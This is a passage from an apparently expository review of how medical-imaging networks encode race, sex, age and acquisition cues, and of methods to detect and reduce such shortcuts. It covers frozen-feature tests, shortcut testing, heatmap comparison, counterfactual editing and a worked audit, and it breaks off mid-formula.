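The last layer of a disease-detection network turns a list of numbers, called features, into a score for each disease. In a DenseNet-121, the list has 1,024 numbers. Banerjee and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such a network to predict race, so the new layer had to work with the existing features. It reached the AUC of 0.86 mentioned earlier for Black patients. The features of a network trained to re-identify individual patients gave 0.83. The team had reasoned beforehand that a good score would suggest the network had implicitly learned to recognise race.

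Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, objected that the test can succeed even if the disease score ignores race completely. A made-up network with two features shows how:

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Disease score (sum) | Group score (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
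| Ill, group Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Healthy, group X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, group Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The disease layer adds the two features and outputs 3 for every ill patient and 1 for every healthy patient, whatever their group. A new layer that subtracts feature 2 from feature 1 separates the groups perfectly. The frozen-feature test would therefore show that the network encodes the group perfectly, even though its output does not depend on the group.

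Glocker and colleagues also ran the test on networks that could not have learned about race from diagnosing patients. These are their AUCs for race on CheXpert:

| Source of the frozen features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
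| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network that had never seen an X-ray did as well at predicting race as one trained to diagnose disease from X-rays. General-purpose features evidently preserve enough of an X-ray for a new layer to predict race from them, so a score of 0.78 is almost no evidence of what the disease network learned. A low score would be more informative, because the disease layer is also a single layer, and if a new one can't predict race from the features, the disease layer probably can't use that information either.

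### What Glocker and colleagues did instead

The team trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUC for race was on average about 0.17 higher than the disease network's in the frozen-feature test, but it was no better at detecting disease. The disease network had therefore kept much less information about race than it could have. This and the lack of improvement in detecting disease are evidence against heavy use of race, though a network that already used race a little might not improve either.

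They then looked at the main directions in which the features varied between patients. In the joint network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. A disease layer could therefore ignore most of the variation linked to race. In the ordinary disease network, the plots showed no obvious grouping by race or sex, but younger patients clustered towards "no finding". Black patients' scores for effusion were slightly shifted in the plots, and statistical tests also suggested this shift.

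Lastly, they compared errors between groups. They used one decision threshold for all patients, set to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. This rate is the share of patients without a label who are wrongly given it. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient classified as healthy. Black patients' false-positive rate for this label was 3 percentage points above the target in CheXpert and 5 points above it in MIMIC-CXR. For effusion, their rate was 4 and 5 points below the target, respectively.

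Glocker and colleagues then redrew the test sets so that the racial groups had equal sizes and similar ages and disease rates. The gaps for "no finding" almost disappeared. A false-positive rate counts only patients without the label, so equalizing disease rates can't change it directly. The gaps probably shrank because the new test sets matched ages and the mix of other conditions, since Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the other groups. The differences for effusion remained, and on CheXpert the network was also worse at ranking Black patients. The team found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak links.

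### Removing an attribute from the features

A more direct test is to remove the attribute from the model's features and see what happens to the diagnosis. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports this test for 24 attributes and ten findings in MIMIC-CXR, using the frozen features of six large pretrained models. For each attribute, the researchers subtracted the part of every feature that a linear formula could predict from that attribute. They trained one classifier on the original features and another on the reduced ones, and used the difference in AUC as a measure of how much the diagnosis depended on the attribute.

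| Attribute | AUC for predicting it from the features | Average loss of AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these attributes to find in the features and the least useful for diagnosis. The loss depended mainly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding in that hospital's patients, and this association explained about half of the variation in it. The attributes ranked in almost the same order in all six models.

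The experiment probably understates how much an existing diagnostic model uses race. The researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could learn to use other information instead. They also removed only the information a linear model could capture, and a small neural network could still recognise race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. Finally, the AUC loss averaged over all patients can be tiny even if the cue shifts errors from one group to another.

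The same study found an average difference of 0.069 in AUC between the racial groups with the highest and lowest scores, and removing race barely changed it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the difference between the highest and lowest of four scores is always positive, even if the groups differ only by luck, and the smaller groups had few patients.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a different result for age. When they removed information about sex, race and age together from the features of CheXpert images, age-related gaps in underdiagnosis shrank. They measured underdiagnosis as the rate at which ill patients received the label "no finding", which depends on a threshold, whereas the MIMIC-CXR study compared AUCs, which do not. The two results are therefore compatible, and Askari and Golnari's result suggests that encoded age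 can affect which patients get a wrong answer.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, treated encoding as a dial that they could turn. Their method, ShorT, checks whether differences in error between groups move with it. For age, it works as follows:

1. Give a network two last layers that share the same features, one for the disease and one for the patient's age.
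2. During training, multiply the age layer's influence on the shared features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one makes them carry less.
3. Repeat this with 25 factors and five random starts for each, which gives 125 networks.
4. Apply the frozen-feature test to every network to measure how strongly it encodes age.
5. Measure how much each network's error rates change with age.
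6. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly also have more uneven errors, leaving out those with poor diagnostic performance.

Brown and colleagues first used chest X-rays from the NIH dataset. Guessing the average age for every patient gave a mean error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age had a mean error of 6.4 years. Predicting age from the features of an ordinary effusion network gave an error of 11.9 years, so that network encoded age only weakly. Its errors were nevertheless uneven.

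The team then changed how well age predicted effusion by dropping selected patients from the training data. They also applied ShorT to an enlarged heart and race in CheXpert, and to acne and age in a skin-image model. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more uneven errors. (Brown and colleagues report the age results with the opposite sign, because they measure encoding by the error in predicting age.)

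| Condition and attribute | Average age gap, with and without the condition | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | about 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart and race | – | 0.47 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

The effusion experiments are strong evidence because the researchers created the shortcut and the method detected it. They also show that the frozen-feature test is a poor measure of errors. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

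This result is the clearest sign here that a diagnostic network can depend on a patient's race. Some of the networks that encoded race less detected an enlarged heart just as well, and their error rates were more even across groups, so the original network gained nothing from whatever information about race it used.

The acne model had markedly uneven errors and encoded age strongly, but Brown and colleagues found no clear shortcut. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that labels may be less accurate for them. However, the acne correlation of 0.18 narrowly missed statistical significance, and the original effusion correlation of 0.22 narrowly reached it. These results are too similar to show that only the effusion model took a shortcut.

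ShorT tests whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size. Reducing the age information in the features can also damage other information, and in the original effusion data the networks with the least age information were worse at diagnosis. Part of the change in errors may therefore come from that damage.

### Encoding and errors at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same relationship on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods, some of which try to remove information about the attribute or make errors more even across groups. They counted the mistakes that would leave an ill patient untreated, which are false positives for "no finding" and false negatives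 for the diseases. The rate of these mistakes differed between age groups by as much as 30 percentage points.

Networks that encoded demographic attributes more strongly had larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, although they note that encoding alone does not prove unfairness. Their correlations fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because changing the training settings alters more than the encoding. For example, a setting that makes a network learn less of everything could reduce both the encoding and the gaps.

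The team then tested the MIMIC-CXR networks on images from five other datasets. Networks that diagnosed well on MIMIC-CXR also tended to do so on the other datasets, but those with similar error rates across patient groups on MIMIC-CXR often had less similar rates on the others. Across 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between the gap in error rates on MIMIC-CXR and the gap on the other datasets was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where choosing the network with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR would tend to select one with a larger gap on the other datasets.

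In another example, a network trained on CheXpert wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the network's error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap between them.

Yang and colleagues also asked which network a hospital should choose if it has no data from the site where it will use the network. Across 42 settings, networks with the least encoding had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than networks chosen for the smallest gap at the original site. Encoding may therefore be a useful warning about future performance, even if it is poor evidence of what a particular model does now.

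### Equal rankings and unequal errors

A network can rank patients equally well in two groups and still make very different mistakes, because a hospital has to turn scores into decisions. Suppose that all scores in group B are 0.2 lower than the corresponding scores in group A, and the network flags every patient with a score above 0.55:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of ill patients | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 |
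| Scores of healthy patients | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |
| AUC | 15/16 | 15/16 |
| Ill patients flagged | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Subtracting 0.2 from every score in group B leaves their order unchanged, so the group's AUC stays the same. But group B now has fewer false alarms and more missed illness. Lowering its threshold to 0.35 would give both groups the same error rates without retraining.

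Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in many chest X-ray models. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on frozen features from each of nine public networks, giving 117 models. Each model had one threshold, set to detect 80% of positive cases in the validation data. To test whether differences between groups exceeded chance, they repeatedly resampled patients, keeping all of each patient's images together because X-rays of the same person are not independent.

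| Difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Same difference expected by chance | about 4 | about 3 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of less than half a standard deviation is enough to lower a false-positive rate from 25% to 13%. The results for sex were similar. In MIMIC-CXR, AUC did not differ significantly between the sexes, but the false-positive rate did in 93 models. For age, however, the models also ranked patients less accurately in some age groups than in others.

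In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest false-positive rate also had the most missed findings in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models typically gave false positives on 13 in 100 X-rays of Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 in 100 of White patients. They typically detected 50% of the findings in the Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in the White patients.

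The rankings may have been unequal even though the differences in AUC were not significant. In MIMIC-CXR, a difference had to be about 0.08 to be significant for a typical model, and the median observed difference was 0.06. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test whether separate thresholds would solve the problem. They also trained classifiers on features from a network with random weights and from networks pretrained on racially balanced data. False-positive rates still differed in both cases, so racial imbalance in the pretraining data is unlikely to be the main cause.

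Knowing that the differences arise at the threshold does not explain why the scores shift. One group may have more of other illnesses that resemble the finding, or may have been X-rayed on different equipment. The differences usually remained when the researchers compared patients of similar age whose X-rays had the same projection, which makes those two explanations less likely on their own. The model could also be using race as a shortcut. If it recognised race and subtracted a fixed amount from every Black patient's score, it would produce exactly the pattern in the table of groups A and B. Such a model would still have equal AUCs, so equal AUCs are no evidence that a model ignores race. Unequal error rates don't prove that it uses race either, because other illnesses or different equipment could also cause them.

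### When does using a cue cause harm?

Banerjee and colleagues regard hidden encoding as an enormous risk because doctors can't check it. They argue that if a model used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell. This is partly right, since a radiologist may notice that the model missed a particular effusion but can't see in the X-rays that it misses more of them in one group. However, a hospital that records race and has reliable diagnoses could find the pattern by comparing the model's error rates across groups.

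*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model trained on images and text encoded much more demographic information than radiologists could recognise, and that its diagnostic errors differed more between demographic groups than radiologists' errors did. The model underdiagnosed some groups, including female, younger and Black patients. These findings are a good reason to investigate the model, but they do not show that the encoding caused the errors.

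The opposing position is that encoding is weak evidence of harm. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, argues that finding demographic information shows where a model could use it, and that researchers can then test for use directly. This position seems to fit the evidence better. If random networks encode race, encoding alone can't show that a diagnostic model is harmful. But Brown and colleagues found a case in which uneven errors did track the encoding of race, so encoding shouldn't be assumed harmless either.

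Even when a model is shown to use an attribute, this is not always harmful. Breast cancer is much more common in women, so a model that ignored sex would give worse estimates. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's causal effect on the disease. This is hard for race, because it may be linked to disease only through social conditions that vary between places.

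The effusion labels in MIMIC-CXR show how using a cue in the same way can be accurate in one hospital and harmful in another. In Glocker and colleagues' sample, 27% of X-rays from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients had the label. Suppose a model uses these rates, and a White patient and a Black patient have X-rays with the same visible signs, which are three times as likely with an effusion as without one. The odds of an effusion rise from 27:73 to 81:73 for the White patient, a probability of 53%, and from 16:84 to 48:84 for the Black patient, a probability of 36%. With a threshold of 50%, the model flags only the White patient.

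If the labels are correct, both probabilities are accurate for that hospital's patients, but the model will tend to miss more effusions in Black patients. If doctors there had overlooked effusions in Black patients, the 16% would be too low, and so would the model's 36%. Testing the model against the same doctors' labels would not reveal this error. If the model were used at another hospital, where 27% of X-rays in both groups show an effusion, the correct probability for the Black patient would be 53%, but the model would still give 36%.

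Relying on acquisition cues can shift a model's scores in the same direction for every patient at a new hospital. A model may learn to raise its score for portable X-rays because its training hospital uses portable machines mainly for the very ill. If the new hospital uses them for nearly everyone, the model will raise nearly every score, and its old threshold will produce too many false alarms.

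## How can hidden cues be detected and reduced?

A hospital needs to find such a cue before it relies on a model. A background-only test is the simplest check, but some images, such as microscope slides filled with tissue, have no background. Erukude and colleagues therefore looked for a test that works on whole images.

### Transforming and scrambling whole images

Their test has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and record its accuracy.
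2. Apply the same transform to every image.
3. Train a new network on the transformed images and test it on transformed images.
4. Compare the two accuracies. If accuracy holds steady or rises, suspect a hidden cue. If it falls, the network was probably using visible content.

They tried three transforms. The Fourier transform represents the picture as a sum of waves. The wavelet transform splits the picture into coarse averages and fine differences. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, turns the first two pixels of the eight-pixel row (136 and 122) into an average of 129 and a half-difference of 7, apart from a scaling factor. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 5-by-5 square around it, which removes specks and grain but keeps edges.

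In the master's thesis *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) added a scrambling test, which cuts each picture into square tiles and shuffles them. All the networks were VGG16s. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset (test images) | Guessing | Original | Fourier | Wavelet | Median | Single pixels shuffled | 32-pixel tiles shuffled |
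|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (1,904) | 10 | 59 | 38 | 50 | 55 | 10 | 30 |
| Natural Images (709) | 14 | 85 | 77 | 73 | 82 | 40 | 39 |
| Lung CT (224) | 25 | 70 | 54 | 69 | 69 | 38 | 42 |
| COIL-20 (140) | 5 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Yale Faces (90) | 7 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 19 | 13 |
| Caltech 20 (368) | 5 | 37 | 30 | 35 | 39 | 12 | 8 |

Imagenette and Natural Images contain photographs from many sources. The CT scans, COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) and Yale Faces come from more controlled conditions, and earlier studies found signs of hidden cues in them. Caltech 20 is a mixture.

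The Fourier version lowered accuracy on both kinds of dataset, so it can't separate them. The wavelet version separated them better, lowering accuracy by 9 and 12 points on the natural photographs and by almost nothing on the suspect datasets. Median filtering followed by the wavelet transform gave nearly the same result. Erukude and colleagues conclude that the method can distinguish hidden cues from visible content.

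That conclusion is too strong for six datasets, and each of the suspect ones has another explanation. The 10-point rise on Yale Faces is 9 of 90 pictures, which could easily be luck. COIL-20 shows each object at every five degrees of rotation, so if the split was random, nearly every test picture had a near-duplicate in the training set. A network could reach 100% on it from the objects' shapes alone, with or without a wavelet transform. More generally, an easy dataset contains more evidence than a network needs, so removing some of it need not reduce accuracy.

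The median filter erases most fine grain, so it should weaken any cue in the grain and reduce accuracy. Steady accuracy after filtering is evidence against that kind of cue, although a cue in the shading could survive.

Erukude also applied the transforms to 20-by-20-pixel background crops. If the transforms bring out hidden signals, accuracy on suspect crops should rise. The Haar wavelet raised accuracy from 44% to 56% on the CT scans and from 28% to 31% on COIL-20, but lowered it from 18% to 16% on Yale Faces. Median filtering plus the wavelet lowered accuracy to 33% on the CT scans and 11% on Yale Faces.

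The scrambling results are just as hard to interpret, because shuffling an image's pixels keeps its mix of colours. Erukude takes scores above guessing on shuffled pixels as a sign of bias, but blue sky behind the aeroplanes could be enough to produce such scores. The network did about 2.8 times as well as guessing on both Natural Images and Yale Faces, though only Yale Faces was supposed to have a strong hidden cue.

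Images cut into large shuffled tiles also contain at least as much information as images with shuffled pixels, because shuffling the pixels of the first kind produces the second. Yet the network did worse on the large tiles in four of the six datasets. The scores evidently depend both on how much usable information is left and on how well a VGG16 processes each kind of image.

A transform test can still be a quick first screen. Researchers could calibrate it by planting a faint cue of known strength in a clean dataset and checking that the test responds, much as Zhang and colleagues did for their contrast and sharpness detectors.

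### Comparing heatmaps across models

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, show where in an image a network found evidence, but not what the evidence was. They work for a cue in one place, such as a metal marker. If a network recognises the scanner from the grain in the lungs, however, the map highlights the lungs and looks reassuring. If the grain is equally informative everywhere, no region stands out. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which some maps barely changed after researchers randomised the network's weights, which suggests that the maps partly trace edges in the image.

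Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare heatmaps statistically instead of inspecting them one at a time. Their method, OSCAR, requires a suspected attribute, such as sex, and three networks. The test model T is the one under audit. The baseline B makes the same diagnosis but learned from data in which the attribute does not predict it. The attribute model S predicts the attribute itself. The method then works as follows:

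1. Make a heatmap for every test image with each network.
2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions of each heatmap by average importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Measure how far T and S agree beyond what B explains.

The last step uses a partial correlation. If r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, it is

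$$r_{TS\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TS}-r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the test and attribute models correlate at 0.8 with each other, and at 0.5 and 0.4 with the baseline. Controlling for the baseline, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.79, or about 0.76. Most of the agreement remains, so the test model seems to use regions where sex is visible for some reason other than the disease.

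For the chest X-ray experiment, Achara and colleagues made sex an almost perfect predictor of effusion in CheXpert. Of 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with an effusion, 4,975 showed men without one, and the other 50 broke this pattern. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3. When the team raised the share of images that broke the pattern to 40%, the partial correlation fell towards zero and accuracy in the worst-served group improved.

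In the same experiment, the ResNet50's encoding of sex hardly changed. A simple classifier could predict sex from the model's frozen features with an AUC of 0.92 after biased training and 0.91 after balanced training. This test would therefore have missed the change in the model's behaviour that OSCAR detected.

The team also used the maps to weaken suspect regions inside the trained network, without retraining it. In a ResNet50 that had learned to link blond hair with women in photographs of faces, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, the same measure rose only from 26% to 30% with ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% with InceptionV3. Achara and colleagues suggest that signs of sex are spread across the chest, partly through the shadow of breast tissue, while effusions vary in position. If so, weakening the regions that carry the cue would also weaken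 signs of the disease.

OSCAR can only test for a suspected attribute if someone has recorded it. It also ranks image regions by how much they matter, so it would have little to rank if a cue were spread perfectly evenly across the image. Its significance tests probably make results look more significant than they are, because they treat regions as interchangeable. The ResNet50 heatmaps start as 7 by 7 grids, which the team enlarged and cut into 196 or 784 regions, so neighbouring regions have nearly the same values.

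### Editing one finding at a time

Changing an X-ray and checking how the model's answer changes is a more direct test of what the model uses. In counterfactual editing, a program adds one finding, such as an enlarged heart, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. If the model's score for an unrelated condition then rises, the model has reacted to something it should have ignored.

Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, an X-ray editor that combines a public image-editing program with RoentGen, which generates X-rays from text. RoentMod compresses an X-ray into a shorter code, adds random noise, and removes the noise in steps, guided by a written prompt.

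Two readers checked 800 edited images, made by applying eight prompts to each of 100 normal X-rays, and judged 93% realistic. For six of the findings, the requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of images. The team dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%.

The editor sometimes changed more than the requested finding. Of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs (oedema), 92% also had an enlarged heart. That is medically plausible, because heart failure often causes oedema. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings.

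Cooke and colleagues then edited normal MIMIC-CXR images and compared four diagnostic models' scores before and after. In all four, adding a single finding could raise the scores for other conditions. Scores for pneumonia or oedema from ElixrB, a large pretrained model, rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, was affected least, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

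Some of these reactions were correct, since a model should detect an enlarged heart if the editor has drawn one. A higher hernia score after adding oedema is harder to justify. Percentiles can also exaggerate a reaction. If nearly all scans have a hernia probability below 1%, a tiny increase can move an image above half of them in the ranking.

The models may also have responded to the editing. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edited images may contain changes too subtle for the readers to see, and RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, where oedema and portable images may be correlated. Running normal images through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest would be a useful control, because any shift in the scores would come from the editing rather than the finding.

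The team next trained a network on real NIH images together with edited versions of them. Most of the unwanted reactions disappeared. On held-out NIH images, the new network had higher AUCs for all six findings than an existing network trained only on NIH images, for example 0.90 compared with 0.77 for oedema. On PadChest, its AUCs were higher for five of the six findings, by 0.01 to 0.11, but slightly lower for lung masses (0.833 compared with 0.841). Other differences in training between the two networks may explain part of the gain.

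The remedy also introduced a small shortcut. Every edited image had exactly one added finding, so the new network learned to lower its scores for other findings once it detected one, even though many real patients have several.

### Masking, cropping and evening out contrast

Changing every image before training is simpler than making counterfactuals. Sutariya and Petersen tested three such methods on chest X-rays:

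- Lung masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them.
- Lung cropping cuts the picture down to a rectangle that contains both lungs.
- CLAHE, short for contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, evens out contrast separately in small tiles and caps the adjustment so that it does not inflate noise.

They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect disease in 34,400 MIMIC-CXR images, one per patient, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They tested the networks on 1,430 other MIMIC-CXR images, balanced across four racial and ethnic groups, and on 51,627 CheXpert images. They used the frozen-feature test to measure how strongly each network encoded race.

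| Method | Race AUC: MIMIC / CheXpert | Diagnostic AUC: MIMIC / CheXpert | Average diagnostic gap between groups: MIMIC / CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 / 0.623 | 0.764 / 0.742 | 0.033 / 0.078 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 / 0.566 | 0.759 / 0.696 | 0.032 / 0.079 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 / 0.593 | 0.763 / 0.738 | 0.035 / 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 / 0.624 | 0.765 / 0.738 | 0.028 / 0.071 |

Within MIMIC-CXR, no method changed race encoding much. On CheXpert, masking removed nearly half of the race signal above guessing (from 0.123 to 0.066), but also about a fifth of the diagnostic signal. Cropping removed a quarter of the race signal and almost none of the diagnostic signal. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can effectively reduce racial shortcut learning.

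The CheXpert result supports a weaker claim. The team used CheXpert only for evaluation, so the race layer must have learned from MIMIC-CXR. Its lower score on CheXpert may mean that its rule for recognising race transferred badly to another hospital, while the features held as much information about race as before. The unchanged MIMIC-CXR scores are consistent with this explanation. Cropping also did not consistently narrow the diagnostic gap between groups, which fell on CheXpert but rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR.

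Cropping still looks like a sensible default, since it removes borders and markers with almost no downside. Sutariya and Petersen note that their baseline already followed several good practices, such as using only frontal images. They add that the three methods might have a different effect in a more basic set-up with a higher risk of bias.

### Distorting the training images

Data augmentation randomly changes the training images each time the network processes them, so the network cannot rely on features that the changes disturb. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) used unusually strong distortions on 194,359 MIMIC-CXR images, rotating them by up to 90 degrees, slanting them by up to 45 degrees, shrinking them to as little as 40% of their size, and applying a fisheye effect.

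Networks trained this way were worse at recognising demographic attributes, and their disease features held less information about those attributes. Gaps in error rates shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. If these are relative reductions, a 10-point gap between racial groups would still be about 9.5 points. For Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, the gaps shrank by 53% for age and 31% for sex, but the test set had only 243 scans.

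These distortions bend the body's proportions and move it around the frame, so they should weaken cues such as the position of the collarbones more than cues such as exposure or contrast. Random changes to noise, contrast and sharpness target the latter more directly, but they barely reduced the networks' ability to tell X-ray datasets apart in Dack and Dai's experiments. A network can learn to detect a cue despite a distortion if the cue is stronger than the distortion.

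### Why removing one band or region fails

Gichoya and colleagues could delete any one frequency ring, or black out any ninth of the image, and still recognise race. The arithmetic of d′ shows why that is to be expected. When pieces of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add up. Suppose a race signal with an AUC of 0.94, or a d′ of 2.20, consists of six equal parts:

| Parts left | d′ | AUC |
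|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.20 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Deleting one part lowers the AUC by 0.02. To bring the AUC down to 0.55, a filter would have to remove 99.3% of the evidence. If the signs of disease were spread in the same way and gave a diagnostic AUC of 0.85, the same filter would lower that AUC to 0.53.

Cues appear to be harder to remove from real X-rays in one respect. Networks trained on a single ring scored 0.75 to 0.87 for race, more than the 0.74 in the table, so the rings probably repeat much of the same evidence, and deleting one has even less effect. Removing the cue while keeping signs of disease may be easier, however, because a disease can be concentrated in places or frequencies where the cue is weak. Cropping takes advantage of this, but only for cues near the border.

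Methods that remove an attribute from a network's features are more targeted, but they can also leave much of its signal in place. A small neural network could still recognise race after researchers had removed all the information about it that a linear formula could find. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in features, cites research in which traces of bias persisted after similar removals.

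### Breaking the link between cue and label

A cue that is equally common in ill and healthy patients can't help a classifier, so collecting balanced data avoids the need to erase the cue or even know what it looks like. The evidence for balancing is better than for most filters. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network lost its unfair advantage when both hospitals had the same disease rate, and Brown and colleagues found no significant age shortcut after balancing age.

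Balancing a dataset by discarding images makes it smaller. The balancing also has to cover the right variables, because a dataset balanced by sex can still have all its sickest patients on one scanner.

Standardised acquisition tries to prevent differences in how images are made by using the same machines, positions, exposures and software for everyone. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, medical datasets often lack such standards, and a review of studies from 2015 to 2019 found that data for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 other states. Few studies have tested standardised acquisition directly. Standardising files afterwards is a poor substitute, since Dack and Dai's network still identified the source of X-rays even when the images had the same format, size, brightness and contrast.

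If full standardisation is impractical, a hospital could at least send ill and healthy patients to the same machines in mixed order. The machines would still leave traces in the images, but these traces would not predict the diagnosis.

Neither approach guarantees equal errors. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 299 further models on features from 22 networks with varied pretraining and one with random weights. False-positive rates differed significantly between racial groups for 259 of these models on MIMIC-CXR and 140 on CheXpert, but AUCs did not differ significantly for any of them. A team that removes a cue and then compares only AUCs could therefore miss differences in error rates that matter to patients.

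### A worked audit

Suppose a team has 10,000 chest X-rays, one per patient, from two hospitals. The numbers here are invented.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Hospital B | 600 | 5,400 |

The team holds back 2,000 images in the same proportions for testing. Its network reaches an accuracy of 82% and an AUC of 0.85.

Always answering "no pneumonia" would be right 78% of the time (the majority-class rate), so the network's 82% is only four percentage points better. If the network had scored 78%, the team would have needed to check whether it ever answered "pneumonia". Its AUC of 0.85 shows that it ranks patients usefully, but doesn't show how it does so.

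The team next builds a metadata-only baseline, which predicts pneumonia without any image. Hospital A supplied 73% of the pneumonia cases and 31% of the others, so the hospital's name alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.73 − 0.31)/2, or 0.71. A network that recognises the hospital from an image could therefore score well above chance without detecting pneumonia. The team should add scanner, projection, age and sex to the baseline, since scanner model strongly predicted hip-fracture labels in research cited by ShortKit-ML. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the recorded variables reveal little about the label, but unrecorded ones still could.

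In a background-only test, the team crops the same small area outside the body from every image and trains a new network on the crops. With 440 ill and 1,560 healthy patients in the test set, guessing would usually give an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53. A result of 0.70 would mean the background predicts pneumonia about as well as the hospital's name does.

The team should then repeat the test within hospital A, where guessing gives an AUC of roughly 0.46 to 0.54. If the AUC falls into that range, the cue was probably the hospital. If it stays at 0.65, something else in the background differs between ill and healthy patients, such as the use of portable machines. An AUC near 0.5 in the first test would rule out a cue only in this piece of background, because one could still lie in the body's position or in how the image of the lungs was processed.

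In degraded retraining, the team trains new networks on high-pass, low-pass and pixel-shuffled versions of whole images. For each version, one network learns to predict pneumonia and another learns to predict the hospital. Suppose that on shuffled images the AUC is 0.97 for the hospital and 0.72 for pneumonia, but only 0.58 for pneumonia within hospital A. Most of the apparent pneumonia signal in these images would then come from the difference between hospitals. The 0.58 could reflect real disease, because pneumonia whitens the lungs and so changes the mix of grey levels, which shuffling preserves. If the pneumonia AUC fell to 0.5 in every version, the team would have found no sign of a diffuse cue, though the networks might have failed to learn one that was there.

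**External validation.** Hospital C played no part in the training. A lower score there could come from a shortcut, but also from different patients or labels. To separate these explanations, the team trains a second network in which the hospital no longer predicts pneumonia. It can do this without discarding images by giving each one the weight

$$w=\frac{P(\text{label})\,P(\text{hospital})}{P(\text{label and hospital})}$$

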